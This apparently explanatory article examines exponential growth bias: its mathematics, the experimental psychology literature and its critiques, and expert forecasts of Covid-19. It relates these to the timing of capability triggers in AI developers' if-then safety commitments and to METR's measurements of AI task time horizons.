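# Exponential Growth Bias Among Decision Makers and the Timing of AI Safety Triggers

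## Exponential growth, the bias and commitments to act at a threshold

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage in each period. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and economists later used it to explain why households borrow too much and save too little. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it became part of arguments about why governments act late. It is also relevant to AI governance, because several AI developers have promised to have protections in place by the time a model reaches a stated level of capability, and some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially for years.

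### Growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. That percentage is its growth rate. Such a quantity also doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is the doubling time, T. If the quantity starts at x0, then after a time t it has reached

x(t) = x0 × 2^(t/T)

The growth rate and the doubling time can each be calculated from the other. For a growth rate g per period, the doubling time is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which for small rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe an imagined epidemic in which cases that rise by 26% a day double in three days and cases that rise by 9% a day double in eight. Exponential growth can also be slow. An economy that grows by 1% a year needs about 70 years to double.

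Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, regardless of the current size. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, give the example of an author who writes five pages a day. After four days the author has 20 pages, while a culture that began with one cell and doubles daily has only 16 cells. After five days there are 25 pages and 32 cells, and after ten days there are 50 pages and 1,024 cells. Exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, but it can look slower at first.

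In the usual illustration, a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a whole pond on day 48. It covered half the pond on day 47, one doubling earlier, though the intuitive answer is day 24. The table compares this patch with one that starts from nothing, grows by a fixed area each day, and also fills the pond on day 48.

| Days before the pond is full | Covered, doubling daily | Covered, fixed area daily |
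|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 79% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% |

For 43 days the doubling patch covers so little of the water that a passer-by would barely notice it, and then the last five doublings cover 97%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that each doubling adds as much growth as all the previous growth combined.

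### Why the curves look alike at first

Growth in a closed system slows as it uses up the available space, hosts or customers. It follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at first, steepest in the middle and flat near a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is the unhindered exponential rate multiplied by the share of capacity still unused. Growth therefore runs at 99% of its unhindered rate when it has reached 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it has reached 10%. Early data contain very little information about where the ceiling lies, and a small counting error is enough to obscure it.

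A straight line resembles the other two because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a stretch much shorter than the doubling time. After two days, 100 cases become about 119 if they grow by 9% a day and 118 if they grow by nine cases a day.

Work on the first Covid-19 wave in Spain shows how little the early part of a curve reveals about the rest. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to the official case counts up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a strict lockdown, when the curve had visibly begun to bend. The model matched the past well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening epidemic to one that kept growing exponentially at a lower rate. It gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak at all. Spain tightened them on 30 March, and the peak came around 18 April. Better records would not have removed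 this uncertainty, because the forecasts still diverged when Castro and colleagues fed the model artificial data with no errors.

AI progress is ambiguous in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data instead and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They argued that the data alone could not rule out either curve, and did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons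 of Frontier AI Models*, METR replies to such fits that when an S-curve is fitted only to its left-hand side, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

That S-curve now looks wrong. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around two hours, so the implied ceiling was about four hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, which it probably would not have needed to do if models had stalled at four. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology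 Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the doubling time on METR's earlier plot was four months. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The more durable part of Ge and colleagues' argument explains where exponential growth comes from. They model AI capability as a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, and show that the product can keep growing steeply as long as a new technology takes off when the last one flattens. On that account, a long exponential run depends on a series of separate advances, and the next one is never guaranteed. Anyone who extrapolates the run is assuming that the advances will continue, which has so far been a good assumption.

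### What the bias is, and what it is not

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as the tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". People see the growth. What they miss is some or all of the compounding, the growth on top of earlier growth. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, turned this into a scale, and classed about a third of a representative American sample as fully biased, meaning that they neglected compounding altogether. For a constant growth rate r over n periods, a person whose accuracy is α expects a starting quantity of 1 to become

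(1 + αr)^n + n(1 − α)r

With α = 1 this is the true exponential, and with α = 0 it is a straight line. Values above 1 describe people who overestimate compounding. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every day for ten days (r = 1, n = 10), it reaches 1,024. A fully biased person (α = 0) expects 11, and a person with α = 0.5 expects about 63, which is too low by a factor of 16. Over a single day, all three values of α give the same answer, 2. The error comes from forecasting several doublings ahead, so a person whose next-day forecasts are always right can still be badly wrong about next month.

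Several other causes of late action are easily mistaken for exponential growth bias. One is present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present over any later time. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, measured both biases in a representative American sample. They treat exponential growth bias as purely an error of perception, whereas present bias may count as a preference, since a person can foresee a debt exactly and still choose to spend today. A one-standard-deviation increase in exponential growth bias predicted about $20,000 less in retirement savings at age 65, and the same increase in present bias predicted about $19,000 less.

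The remedies also differ. People who know they tend to procrastinate benefit from binding themselves in advance. Goda and colleagues warn that for people who misjudge growth, doing so locks in their most distorted choices, because their perceptions are worst at long range and improve as the date approaches. They would do better with room to adjust. A commitment to act at a threshold binds people in advance, so it can prevent procrastination while preserving a threshold that somebody set too high because they underestimated growth.

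Exponential growth bias also differs from unrealistic optimism, which *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* (2021) defines as the underestimation of one's own risk of experiencing harm. An optimist may forecast an epidemic correctly and still expect to be spared, whereas people with exponential growth bias underestimate the epidemic itself, even if they don't expect to be luckier than anyone else.

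An official who does not know how many people carry a virus, or how fast the number is rising, can underestimate an epidemic without being biased. Evidence of exponential growth bias has to come from people who had the figures, or could have had them, and still erred in the predicted direction. For instance, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people remembered a week of coronavirus counts as almost a straight line, too high on the early days and too low on the last two. Ignorance of the totals alone does not easily explain that pattern. People can also overestimate growth. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, point out that epidemic modellers often assume that early growth is exponential. If the true growth is slower, a forecaster who understands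 compounding perfectly will predict too much.

### The form of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. The developer will delay deployment or further development if needed to get them ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines.

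Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that gives patient, interactive advice could supply that expertise to anyone. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point at which the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field.

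If a model has that capability, the developer must meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

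No one can observe the threshold directly. The ideal test would give the model to a group of novices, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. That is out of the question, so developers mostly use tests that are strictly easier than the real task, such as biology questions. A model that fails an easier test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close. The trigger, which is the observable result that sets off the response, therefore has to be something other than the dangerous capability itself. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The safety margin is the distance between the level at which the trigger fires and the level at which harm becomes possible.

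Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon can sign the same commitment as people who never expect it. The second group expects to pay for little beyond the testing. But Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and he doubts that tests will ever fully rule out a capability. Such commitments also suit only those risks where prevention is feasible and matters more than response. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch and react.

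### When the response waits for visible harm

Suppose the pond's owner needs seven days to hire people and clear the lilies. This is the lead time, the time needed to measure, decide and put protections in place. If the patch spreads by a fixed area each day, the owner can wait until it covers 85% of the pond. If it doubles daily, the owner has to start when it covers less than 1%. Starting at 3%, when the lilies first become easy to see, is already two days too late. Exponential growth bias makes this worse, because a biased owner who sees 3% coverage expects to have weeks left. But an unbiased owner who has agreed to wait for visible trouble will also start too late.

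The comparison with AI needs care because the exponential trend is in the length of tasks that models complete, and nobody has shown that danger rises at the same rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts a seven-month doubling time into a claim that systems become "over three times more capable each year", but a model that completes tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as close to advising on a weapon. A specific dangerous skill may appear well before or well after the trend suggests.

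The other difference makes waiting even harder to defend. A pond 3% covered in lilies gives some warning of one that is 50% covered, but in Karnofsky's example there may be no such warning. The first visible harm from a model that can guide a novice to a weapon could be the attack itself, and by then the model's weights may have been out of reach for months. A test result therefore has to trigger the commitment before any harm has occurred. The data are then as sparse as they were for Spain in March 2020, and acting on them risks a false alarm, meaning a costly response to a danger that would have levelled off by itself or come much later.

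## How people misjudge exponential growth

To forecast a growing quantity, a person has to work out from past figures how it is growing and then project that pattern forward. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, treat these as two separate stages, and people can make mistakes in either. They may not notice that the increases are getting larger, or they may notice but get the projection wrong, for instance by giving the third future value when asked for the fifth. Psychologists have disagreed about which stage fails, and about whether people's low forecasts are errors at all, since a few past figures never determine what comes next.

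### The pollution experiment

Levy and Tasoff trace the experimental work to *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Its subjects saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, either as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 or as a graph. Some predicted the index for 1979 by intuition, and others estimated when it would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of the subjects in some conditions gave less than half the expected value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. They did no better when they estimated each of the five years in turn, or when they saw the graph.

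Accounts of the experiment differ on the correct answer. The five figures are powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers, so the index multiplies by 2.718 each year and doubles about every eight months. Five years after 148, it reaches e^10, or 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar gave this value for the same series in their 1977 paper, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. Teichman and Zamir give 25,000, the round number used in the question about timing. The index reaches 25,000 about six weeks later, and most answers were below 2,200, so the difference hardly matters.

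### Three models of the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria thought that people grasp that the quantity multiplies but use too small a multiplier. If the true multiplier per year is e^b, their model gives the forecast k years ahead as

forecast = last value × (α e^(βb))^k

β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Wagenaar and Timmers interpret α as a general willingness to produce large numbers. (Levy and Tasoff also use α, but for an unrelated accuracy score.) In the pollution series, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the subject's yearly multiplier is e^0.2, or about 1.22, so the index grows by 22% a year instead of 172%. At that rate, it takes five years to rise from 148 to about 400, compared with one year on the true curve.

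Those parameters are realistic. Timmers and Wagenaar give a β of about 0.20 for most of the subjects who saw numbers, and only 0.04 for those who saw graphs. Subjects differed mainly in α. Wagenaar and Timmers's most direct evidence came from the year-by-year forecasts, where subjects applied the same low multiplier at every step. They took this to mean that people used the right rule with the wrong parameters, and so went wrong in the first stage, when they estimated the growth rate from the figures.

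The psychologist Gregory Jones did not believe that people use the correct formula for exponential growth. In *Perception of inflation* (1984), he used an experiment by Gideon Keren, who had told Canadian subjects that an object cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in four successive years and that inflation would stay at 70% a year. Keren asked for the price 13 years later. The median answer was $20.70, while the correct answer is $2,971. Wagenaar and Sagaria's model produces the median answer only if the subjects applied the correct formula to a starting price of $5.73 and a period of 2.43 years. Jones saw no reason why they would have replaced the actual price or number of years, since they had been given both.

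Jones proposed instead that people extend the simplest polynomial that fits the figures. For a series that accelerates, this is a quadratic curve, on which each increase exceeds the one before by a fixed amount. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40 for Keren's price, which is far closer to the median answer than the exponential is. The cruder rule of adding the last year's increase of $1.24 thirteen times comes closer still, at $19.12. Jones could also account for the answers of a group of Israelis whom Keren tested after years of high inflation in Israel. Their forecasts were consistently above the quadratic but below the exponential, as one might expect of people who had learned from experience that prices can rise faster than recent figures suggest.

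Wagenaar and Timmers tested the polynomial idea on 128 psychology students in Leiden by changing how many figures they saw. The same stretch of the pollution series can appear as three figures (3, 20, 148) or as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). Seven figures produced forecasts about a third as high as three did. Jones's original account predicts higher forecasts from seven figures, because a polynomial that passes through every figure climbs faster when there are more of them. Jones's later version, which always uses the best-fitting quadratic, is little more accurate. It gives a value between 720 and 740 for three, five or seven figures, whereas the parameters that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted imply typical answers of about 780, 440 and 320, respectively.

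Their own explanation was that people judge growth by the gaps between the first few figures, which are smaller when the figures are closer together in time. But the students who saw three figures had no better sense of the growth rate than those who saw seven. The fitted parameters imply that the first group multiplied the last figure by four or five and the second by slightly more than two, almost regardless of how fast the series was growing. The right multiple was 55 for the slowest series and about 600 for the fastest. On this evidence, someone who checks a rising quantity daily may find it less alarming than someone who checks it weekly.

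Falling series are much easier to extrapolate than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the task, so that an index that fell from 22,026 to 403 over five years would reach 3 after another five. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 series of this kind, with 30 seconds for each. The best quarter of the students gave the right answers, and the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The answer to a falling series has to lie between the last figure and zero, while the answer to a rising series lies far outside the range of the figures given. The result also counts against the idea that people extrapolate in a straight line, because a line through the last two figures of such a series can fall below zero within a year, whereas the students expected too slow a decline.

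The third model, Levy and Tasoff's, underlies their accuracy score. It assumes that people compound the share of growth given by that score and treat the rest as earning nothing more. On this model, even a fully biased person gets a single period right, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's model implies an error straight away. When Levy and Tasoff asked Americans what $100 would become after one period at 4%, 75% correctly answered $104.

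Levy and Tasoff also asked about assets that lose a constant percentage in each period. Twice as many people underestimated the final value as overestimated it. Straight-line thinking produces underestimates here, whereas the Utrecht students erred in the opposite direction. However, the students had to infer the rate of decline from a list of numbers, while Levy and Tasoff told their subjects the rate.

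The table shows where each rule takes the pollution index in 1979.

| Rule | Index in 1979 |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 22,026 |
| Levy and Tasoff, accuracy 0.53 | 4,380 |
| Levy and Tasoff, accuracy 0 (fully biased) | 1,420 |
| Jones, best-fitting quadratic | 950 |
| Last year's increase, repeated | 613 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, α = 1, β = 0.2 (numbers) | 400 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, α = 1, β = 0.04 (graphs) | 180 |

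A person who reads the growth rate correctly but ignores compounding still arrives at 1,420. Many subjects in these experiments answered well below that, so neglect of compounding cannot fully explain their error. They must also have misread the rate, as Wagenaar and Timmers thought. Keren's result shows that people also make mistakes in compounding, because those subjects did not have to work out the rate.

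There may be no single model of how people think when they estimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* separates models of thinking from "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict what people will believe or do. Wagenaar and Sagaria's equation can be useful as an as-if model even if nobody has ever reasoned that way. Teichman and Zamir describe a study in which Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked people to think aloud as they made their estimates. About a third multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods and ignored compounding. Others did the same multiplication and then added something for compounding, usually too little. The rest guessed or made mistakes in the calculation.

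### When people know the growth rate

Levy and Tasoff's survey is the best guide to how common the bias is, because it did not rely on students and its ten main questions all gave the interest rates, so subjects didn't have to infer them. They invited 990 members of a panel that represents American households, and 569 took part. A typical question asked what fixed sum would equal the value of $100 after it had grown at 10% per period for 20 periods. Subjects had a week to answer, could use any tool or ask anyone for help, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer.

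The median accuracy was 0.53. Only 4% of the subjects were fully accurate, while a third were fully biased. The 6% who said they had used an online calculator had a median of 0.96, though Levy and Tasoff could not tell whether the calculator had helped or whether more capable people were more likely to use one. The bias was fairly stable. Of the fully biased people who later answered a second set of questions under the same conditions, 62% were fully biased again.

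People find it hard to use what they already know about interest. One question compared money that grows for nine periods with money that grows for ten. Nine of the periods cancel out, which leaves a single period's interest, and most people can calculate that. Only 19% answered correctly, and 67% erred in the direction the bias predicts. Apparently most respondents did not see that they could simplify the problem.

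Accuracy in the survey was unrelated to education, age, race or sex. But Goda and colleagues found less bias among people with higher IQ scores and more education, and Teichman and Zamir describe the evidence on personal characteristics as mixed. When Christandl and Fetchenhauer offered prizes for the most accurate estimates, people took longer but did no better, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the errors.

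The bias causes larger errors when growth is faster or the horizon is longer. At 5% per period over 20 periods, a fully biased person underestimates the final value by 25%, and a person with an accuracy of 0.9 underestimates it by 5%. Errors of that size are easy to miss in ordinary life. At 1% a day for a year, even the person with an accuracy of 0.9 underestimates it by about 30%. People who have mostly dealt with slow growth over short periods therefore get little warning of how badly they will judge fast growth over long ones.

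### Confidence in wrong answers

A bias does less damage if the people who have it know about it, because they can ask for help. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, measured this awareness in 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students answered 32 questions about compound growth without calculators or phones. A computer picked one question at random, and students could earn up to $25 for an accurate answer to it. Before giving their final answers, they said how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question, under rules that gave them an incentive to be honest.

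Students relying on their own answers would have earned $11.33 on an average question, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. By this measure 86% of the students were overconfident, and the most biased were the most overconfident. The students were better at the task than the American public, and only 16% of them were fully biased.

Students also overestimated the value of a spreadsheet. They offered $4.59 on average to use one, and on almost half of the questions they valued it as highly as the answer itself. Those who received it earned 14 cents more than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetical problems, which a pocket calculator can solve, from conceptual ones. A calculator does not help someone who fails to realise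 that a quantity compounds, because they will enter the wrong sum. Participants in their study also strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

Levy and Tasoff wanted to know why financial advice had not made the bias harmless. They found that the people with the largest errors were the least willing to pay for a correction. This matters for public decisions too, because an adviser or a forecasting model can only correct people who think they need correcting.

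### Graphs, noise and moving pictures

Interest-rate problems test arithmetic as well as perception, and officials more often look at a chart. Teichman and Zamir describe another experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, in which people watched a square on a computer screen, representing a pond, fill with small squares of duckweed at an exponential rate. Asked how long the duckweed would take to cover the whole pond, they overestimated the time. An official who made the same error would overestimate the time left to act.

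In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) showed 521 people scatterplots of linear or exponential trends and asked them to extend the trend, either by pointing to a place on the graph or by giving a number. The researchers also varied the scale of the vertical axis and how widely the points scattered around the trend. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

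People underestimated the growth both when they wrote down a number and when they pointed to a place on the graph, so a reluctance to write down large numbers cannot be the only cause.

Ciccione and colleagues could explain their results with a model of an observer who uses the data well apart from one bias, and who sometimes mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic. This gives Jones's idea a more modest role, since the model requires people to think in quadratics only some of the time. Noise makes the mistake easy because the two curves look much alike over a short stretch. The error was smaller among people who knew more mathematics and when the exponential curve was clean, but real data on a new epidemic or technology are usually noisy.

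People underestimated exponential growth even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the subject was constantly in the news. In a study from that period, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extended 20 epidemic curves. On ordinary graphs, their estimates fell well short of the true values, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced.

### Hamann's critique of the 1975 study

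Hanjo Hamann criticised Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment in the 2022 paper *On Getting It Right by Being Wrong*. As Teichman and Zamir summarise it, Hamann showed that the number series was not exponential and that air pollution does not have to grow exponentially. Subjects could therefore make their own assumptions about what came next, and Wagenaar and Sagaria had no good reason to treat one answer as correct.

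Rounding in the series cannot explain why two-thirds of the subjects answered below 2,200. Rounding to whole numbers does make the yearly multipliers uneven, at 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69, and a careful reader might even conclude that growth had begun to slow. But applying the lowest of the four for five years would still give about 10,200.

The pollution story is a more serious problem. An index that rose from 3 to 148 in four years would have to rise another 149-fold in the next five, and a sensible person may doubt that any city's air pollution could increase that much. The statement that nobody stops the growth rules out a change of policy but does not clearly rule out a natural limit.

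The most fundamental objection is to the expected answer itself, and Jones had already raised it in 1979. A series has no correct continuation unless someone states the rule that produced it. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, which the exponential curve does only after rounding, but the polynomial gives 4,353 for the index in 1979, while the exponential gives 22,026. By the study's standard, a subject who gave the polynomial's answer would have been too low by a factor of five. Most subjects gave even lower answers, but the example shows that the distance from 22,026 does not measure error alone.

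The same objection applies to the later work with number series. Wagenaar and Timmers also asked students to continue a series without stating a rule, though they did tell them to assume that the process went on uninhibited. A β of 0.2 should therefore not be treated as a constant of human perception. Their comparisons between groups are safer, because students who saw three figures and students who saw seven were looking at the same curve, so the right answer, whatever it was, was the same for both.

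Teichman and Zamir conclude that the critique does not undermine the rest of the research, and they are right about the strongest studies. Keren told people the inflation rate and that it would continue, so only one price was correct, and each of Levy and Tasoff's questions also had one correct answer. Neither result depends on the pollution series or on a guess about the future. The critique partly applies to the graph experiments, because people who extend a scatterplot also have to decide what sort of curve produced it.

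### Bias or a reasonable expectation

People may instead give low forecasts because they expect growth to slow. In the real world they would often be right, because most exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. A forecaster who has seen crazes fade and epidemics peak has good reason to lower an exponential forecast.

Some evidence suggests that people do bring such knowledge to the task. Teichman and Zamir report that people estimate the growth of a financial investment more precisely than that of an economy, even though the function is the same. In Keren's study, Israelis, who had seen prices keep rising steeply, gave higher forecasts than Canadians. A pure failure of arithmetic should not depend so much on the subject or on people's experience.

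Expecting growth to slow cannot explain errors about past growth, however. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants who remembered recent case counts as rising in almost a straight line understated the growth by 46%.

The expectation that growth will slow also does not explain why people's answers change with the presentation. Someone who expects an epidemic to level off should expect it whether the dots on the graph are scattered or neat, yet Ciccione and colleagues found less underestimation when the dots formed a clean curve. The clearest evidence against this explanation is still that a third of Levy and Tasoff's sample treated compound interest as simple interest, even though the question had told them that the rate would not change.

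Exponential growth bias is real, but experiments that ask people to continue a real-world series overstate it. People's low answers reflect both a failure to compound and doubts that the trend will continue, and those doubts may be justified. The bias remains when the question states the growth rate, which removes the doubts. The tenfold underestimates reported in 1975 are therefore a poor estimate of how much the bias alone would lower an official's forecast of an epidemic.

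## Tests of experts and officials

The subjects in these experiments were mostly students or members of the public. Officials who face an epidemic can call on advisers, and often have more education and more experience with growing problems, so the results may not apply to them. Researchers often write as though the results do apply. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* states that political decision makers grossly underestimate exponential growth, just as laypeople do. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the plan for a systematic review, extends the claim to people with an advanced education in mathematics. Both papers support these statements by citing earlier work.

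The only earlier direct tests of people with training or public office are a study of one group of legislators in 1975, one set of experiments with economics students, and two surveys of experts in the first weeks of Covid-19. Only the legislators held office, and only the economics students had to answer a question with a single correct answer.

### Legislators in Pennsylvania

Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 paper on the pollution index also reports what appears to be the only direct test of officials, using members of the Pennsylvania state legislature's Joint Conservation Committee. Legislators who deal with conservation presumably see more figures on growing quantities than students do, so testing them was a sensible way to look for an effect of experience.

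Experience did have an effect in the 1975 study. Looking back on the results two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar wrote that it mainly raised α, the general willingness to produce large numbers, rather than improving people's sense of growth. A higher α multiplies all of a person's forecasts by the same factor, however fast the series is growing, so it helps when growth is fast but does harm when growth is slow. If someone with a β of 0.2 goes from an α of 1 to an α of 1.5, their five-year forecast for the pollution index rises from about 400 to about 3,050, which is much closer to the correct 22,026. But the same person would now predict an eightfold increase over five years for a series that grows by 10% a year, when the correct increase is 61%.

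Timmers and Wagenaar thought the task was too hard to reveal differences in skill, like measuring people's strength by asking them to lift 1,000 kilograms. The only way to do reasonably well was to pick large numbers, almost regardless of the series. When they made the task easier by using falling series, people differed widely in β. A legislator with a good sense of growth might have stood out on that version, but they gave it only to students.

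Their summary doesn't mention the committee, so it is weak evidence about legislators. Hamann's objection to the main experiment may also apply to the committee, since legislators could have given low answers because they doubted that pollution would keep rising.

### Students with economic training

Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, avoided that problem by stating the growth rate in four experiments on national income. According to Teichman and Zamir, the "experts" were advanced students of economics and business administration who had taken relevant courses, not working economists, and Christandl and Fetchenhauer compared them with other students.

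One question asked how much national income would rise in 25 years if the economy grew by 5% a year. The correct answer is 238.64%. A blog post (Econlib, 2009) quotes results showing that around 90% of participants answered too low and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the true value. At least seven in ten participants must therefore have answered below 119%, which is half the true value and less than the 125% they would have got by ignoring compounding and multiplying 5% by 25. These figures do not separate trained from untrained participants.

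Training reduced the error. At growth rates above 1%, both groups clearly underestimated the total, but the economics students came closer. At 1%, ignoring compounding causes little error, since the total rises by 28% over 25 years instead of 25%.

The reason for the students' advantage is less clear. *How Economic Laypeople Perceive Economic Growth and Inflation* (Christandl, 2008), the doctoral thesis that contains the same four experiments, attributes the underestimates to inappropriate methods of calculation. If that is right, training helps by supplying a better method. Someone who remembered the rule of 70 could have made an adequate estimate here without any intuition for exponential growth. At 5% a year, income doubles about every 14 years, so 25 years is roughly 1.8 doublings, and the rise is about 245%.

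But economics students also know about economies, and people who have not seen long-run income figures may reject a tripling of national income as absurd and lower their answers. The blog post raises the question of whether people would have made the same mistake about algae. If so, the problem is innumeracy and has little to do with economics. People's slightly better answers about investments suggest that both innumeracy and unfamiliarity with economies play a part. Selection could also account for some of the gap, since people who are comfortable with numbers are more likely to choose economics, and Christandl found that people who enjoy effortful thinking gave more accurate answers. This evidence does not show that a course in economics would improve a given official's judgement.

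### British experts in April 2020

The largest comparison of experts with the public comes from the first wave of Covid-19. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom. All but seven answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one group. Journalists were asking members of these professions for predictions at the time.

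Everyone estimated what four quantities would be on 31 December 2020 and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. Some laypeople had trouble with the instructions, so Recchia and colleagues mainly compared the experts with the laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Median forecast for the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
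|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts did best on all four questions, but their expertise seems to have helped most where they could draw on known facts. They were far ahead on infections and fatality rates. On deaths, the typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the experts did well on fatality rates because they had seen the early published estimates. Laypeople may have given very low figures for infections because they were thinking of the confirmed cases on the news and did not know how many infections went unrecorded.

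The experts were also overconfident. Their 75% ranges contained the true number of deaths 36% of the time and the true number of infections 40% of the time. Across all four questions, an expert's ranges should have captured three outcomes on average but captured only 1.8. The average was 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for laypeople as a whole.

### Why low forecasts were not a clean sign of bias

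The experts' forecast of 30,000 deaths was too low, but the error may not reflect exponential growth bias. Although deaths had recently been growing exponentially, the survey did not ask anyone to continue a curve at a constant rate. The number of deaths by December depended on how long the restrictions lasted, how people behaved when they ended, and whether a second wave followed. A forecaster who understood compounding perfectly could still have expected the country to keep the virus down after the spring.

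The fatality questions are a useful check because a fatality rate does not compound, so misunderstanding exponential growth cannot affect estimates of it. Even so, the experts' median estimate of the worldwide rate was more than twice the true value, and their median for the British rate was somewhat too low. Their ranges contained the worldwide rate 42% of the time and the British rate 57% of the time. If exponential growth bias had been their main problem, their ranges should have missed much more often on deaths and infections than on fatality rates, but they missed only somewhat more often. Most of the failure looks like ordinary overconfidence, which is common among experts in other fields. Recchia and colleagues cite Lin and Bier's analysis of about 5,000 ranges that professionals gave in 27 studies, mostly in applied work. In every study, the ranges contained the truth less than 90%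 of the time, the rate they were meant to achieve.

The experts also disagreed too much for a single shared error to explain their answers. The outcome was less than double the median forecast of 4 million infections, but half of the experts forecast either fewer than about 310,000 or more than about 7.7 million. A bias that pushes everyone in the same direction would not produce forecasts on both sides of the outcome.

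Even the number of infections is uncertain, because nobody counted them. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number by dividing the recorded deaths by an estimate of the British fatality rate that Imperial College London had published in October 2020. If the true rate was lower, there were more infections and the experts' median was further off.

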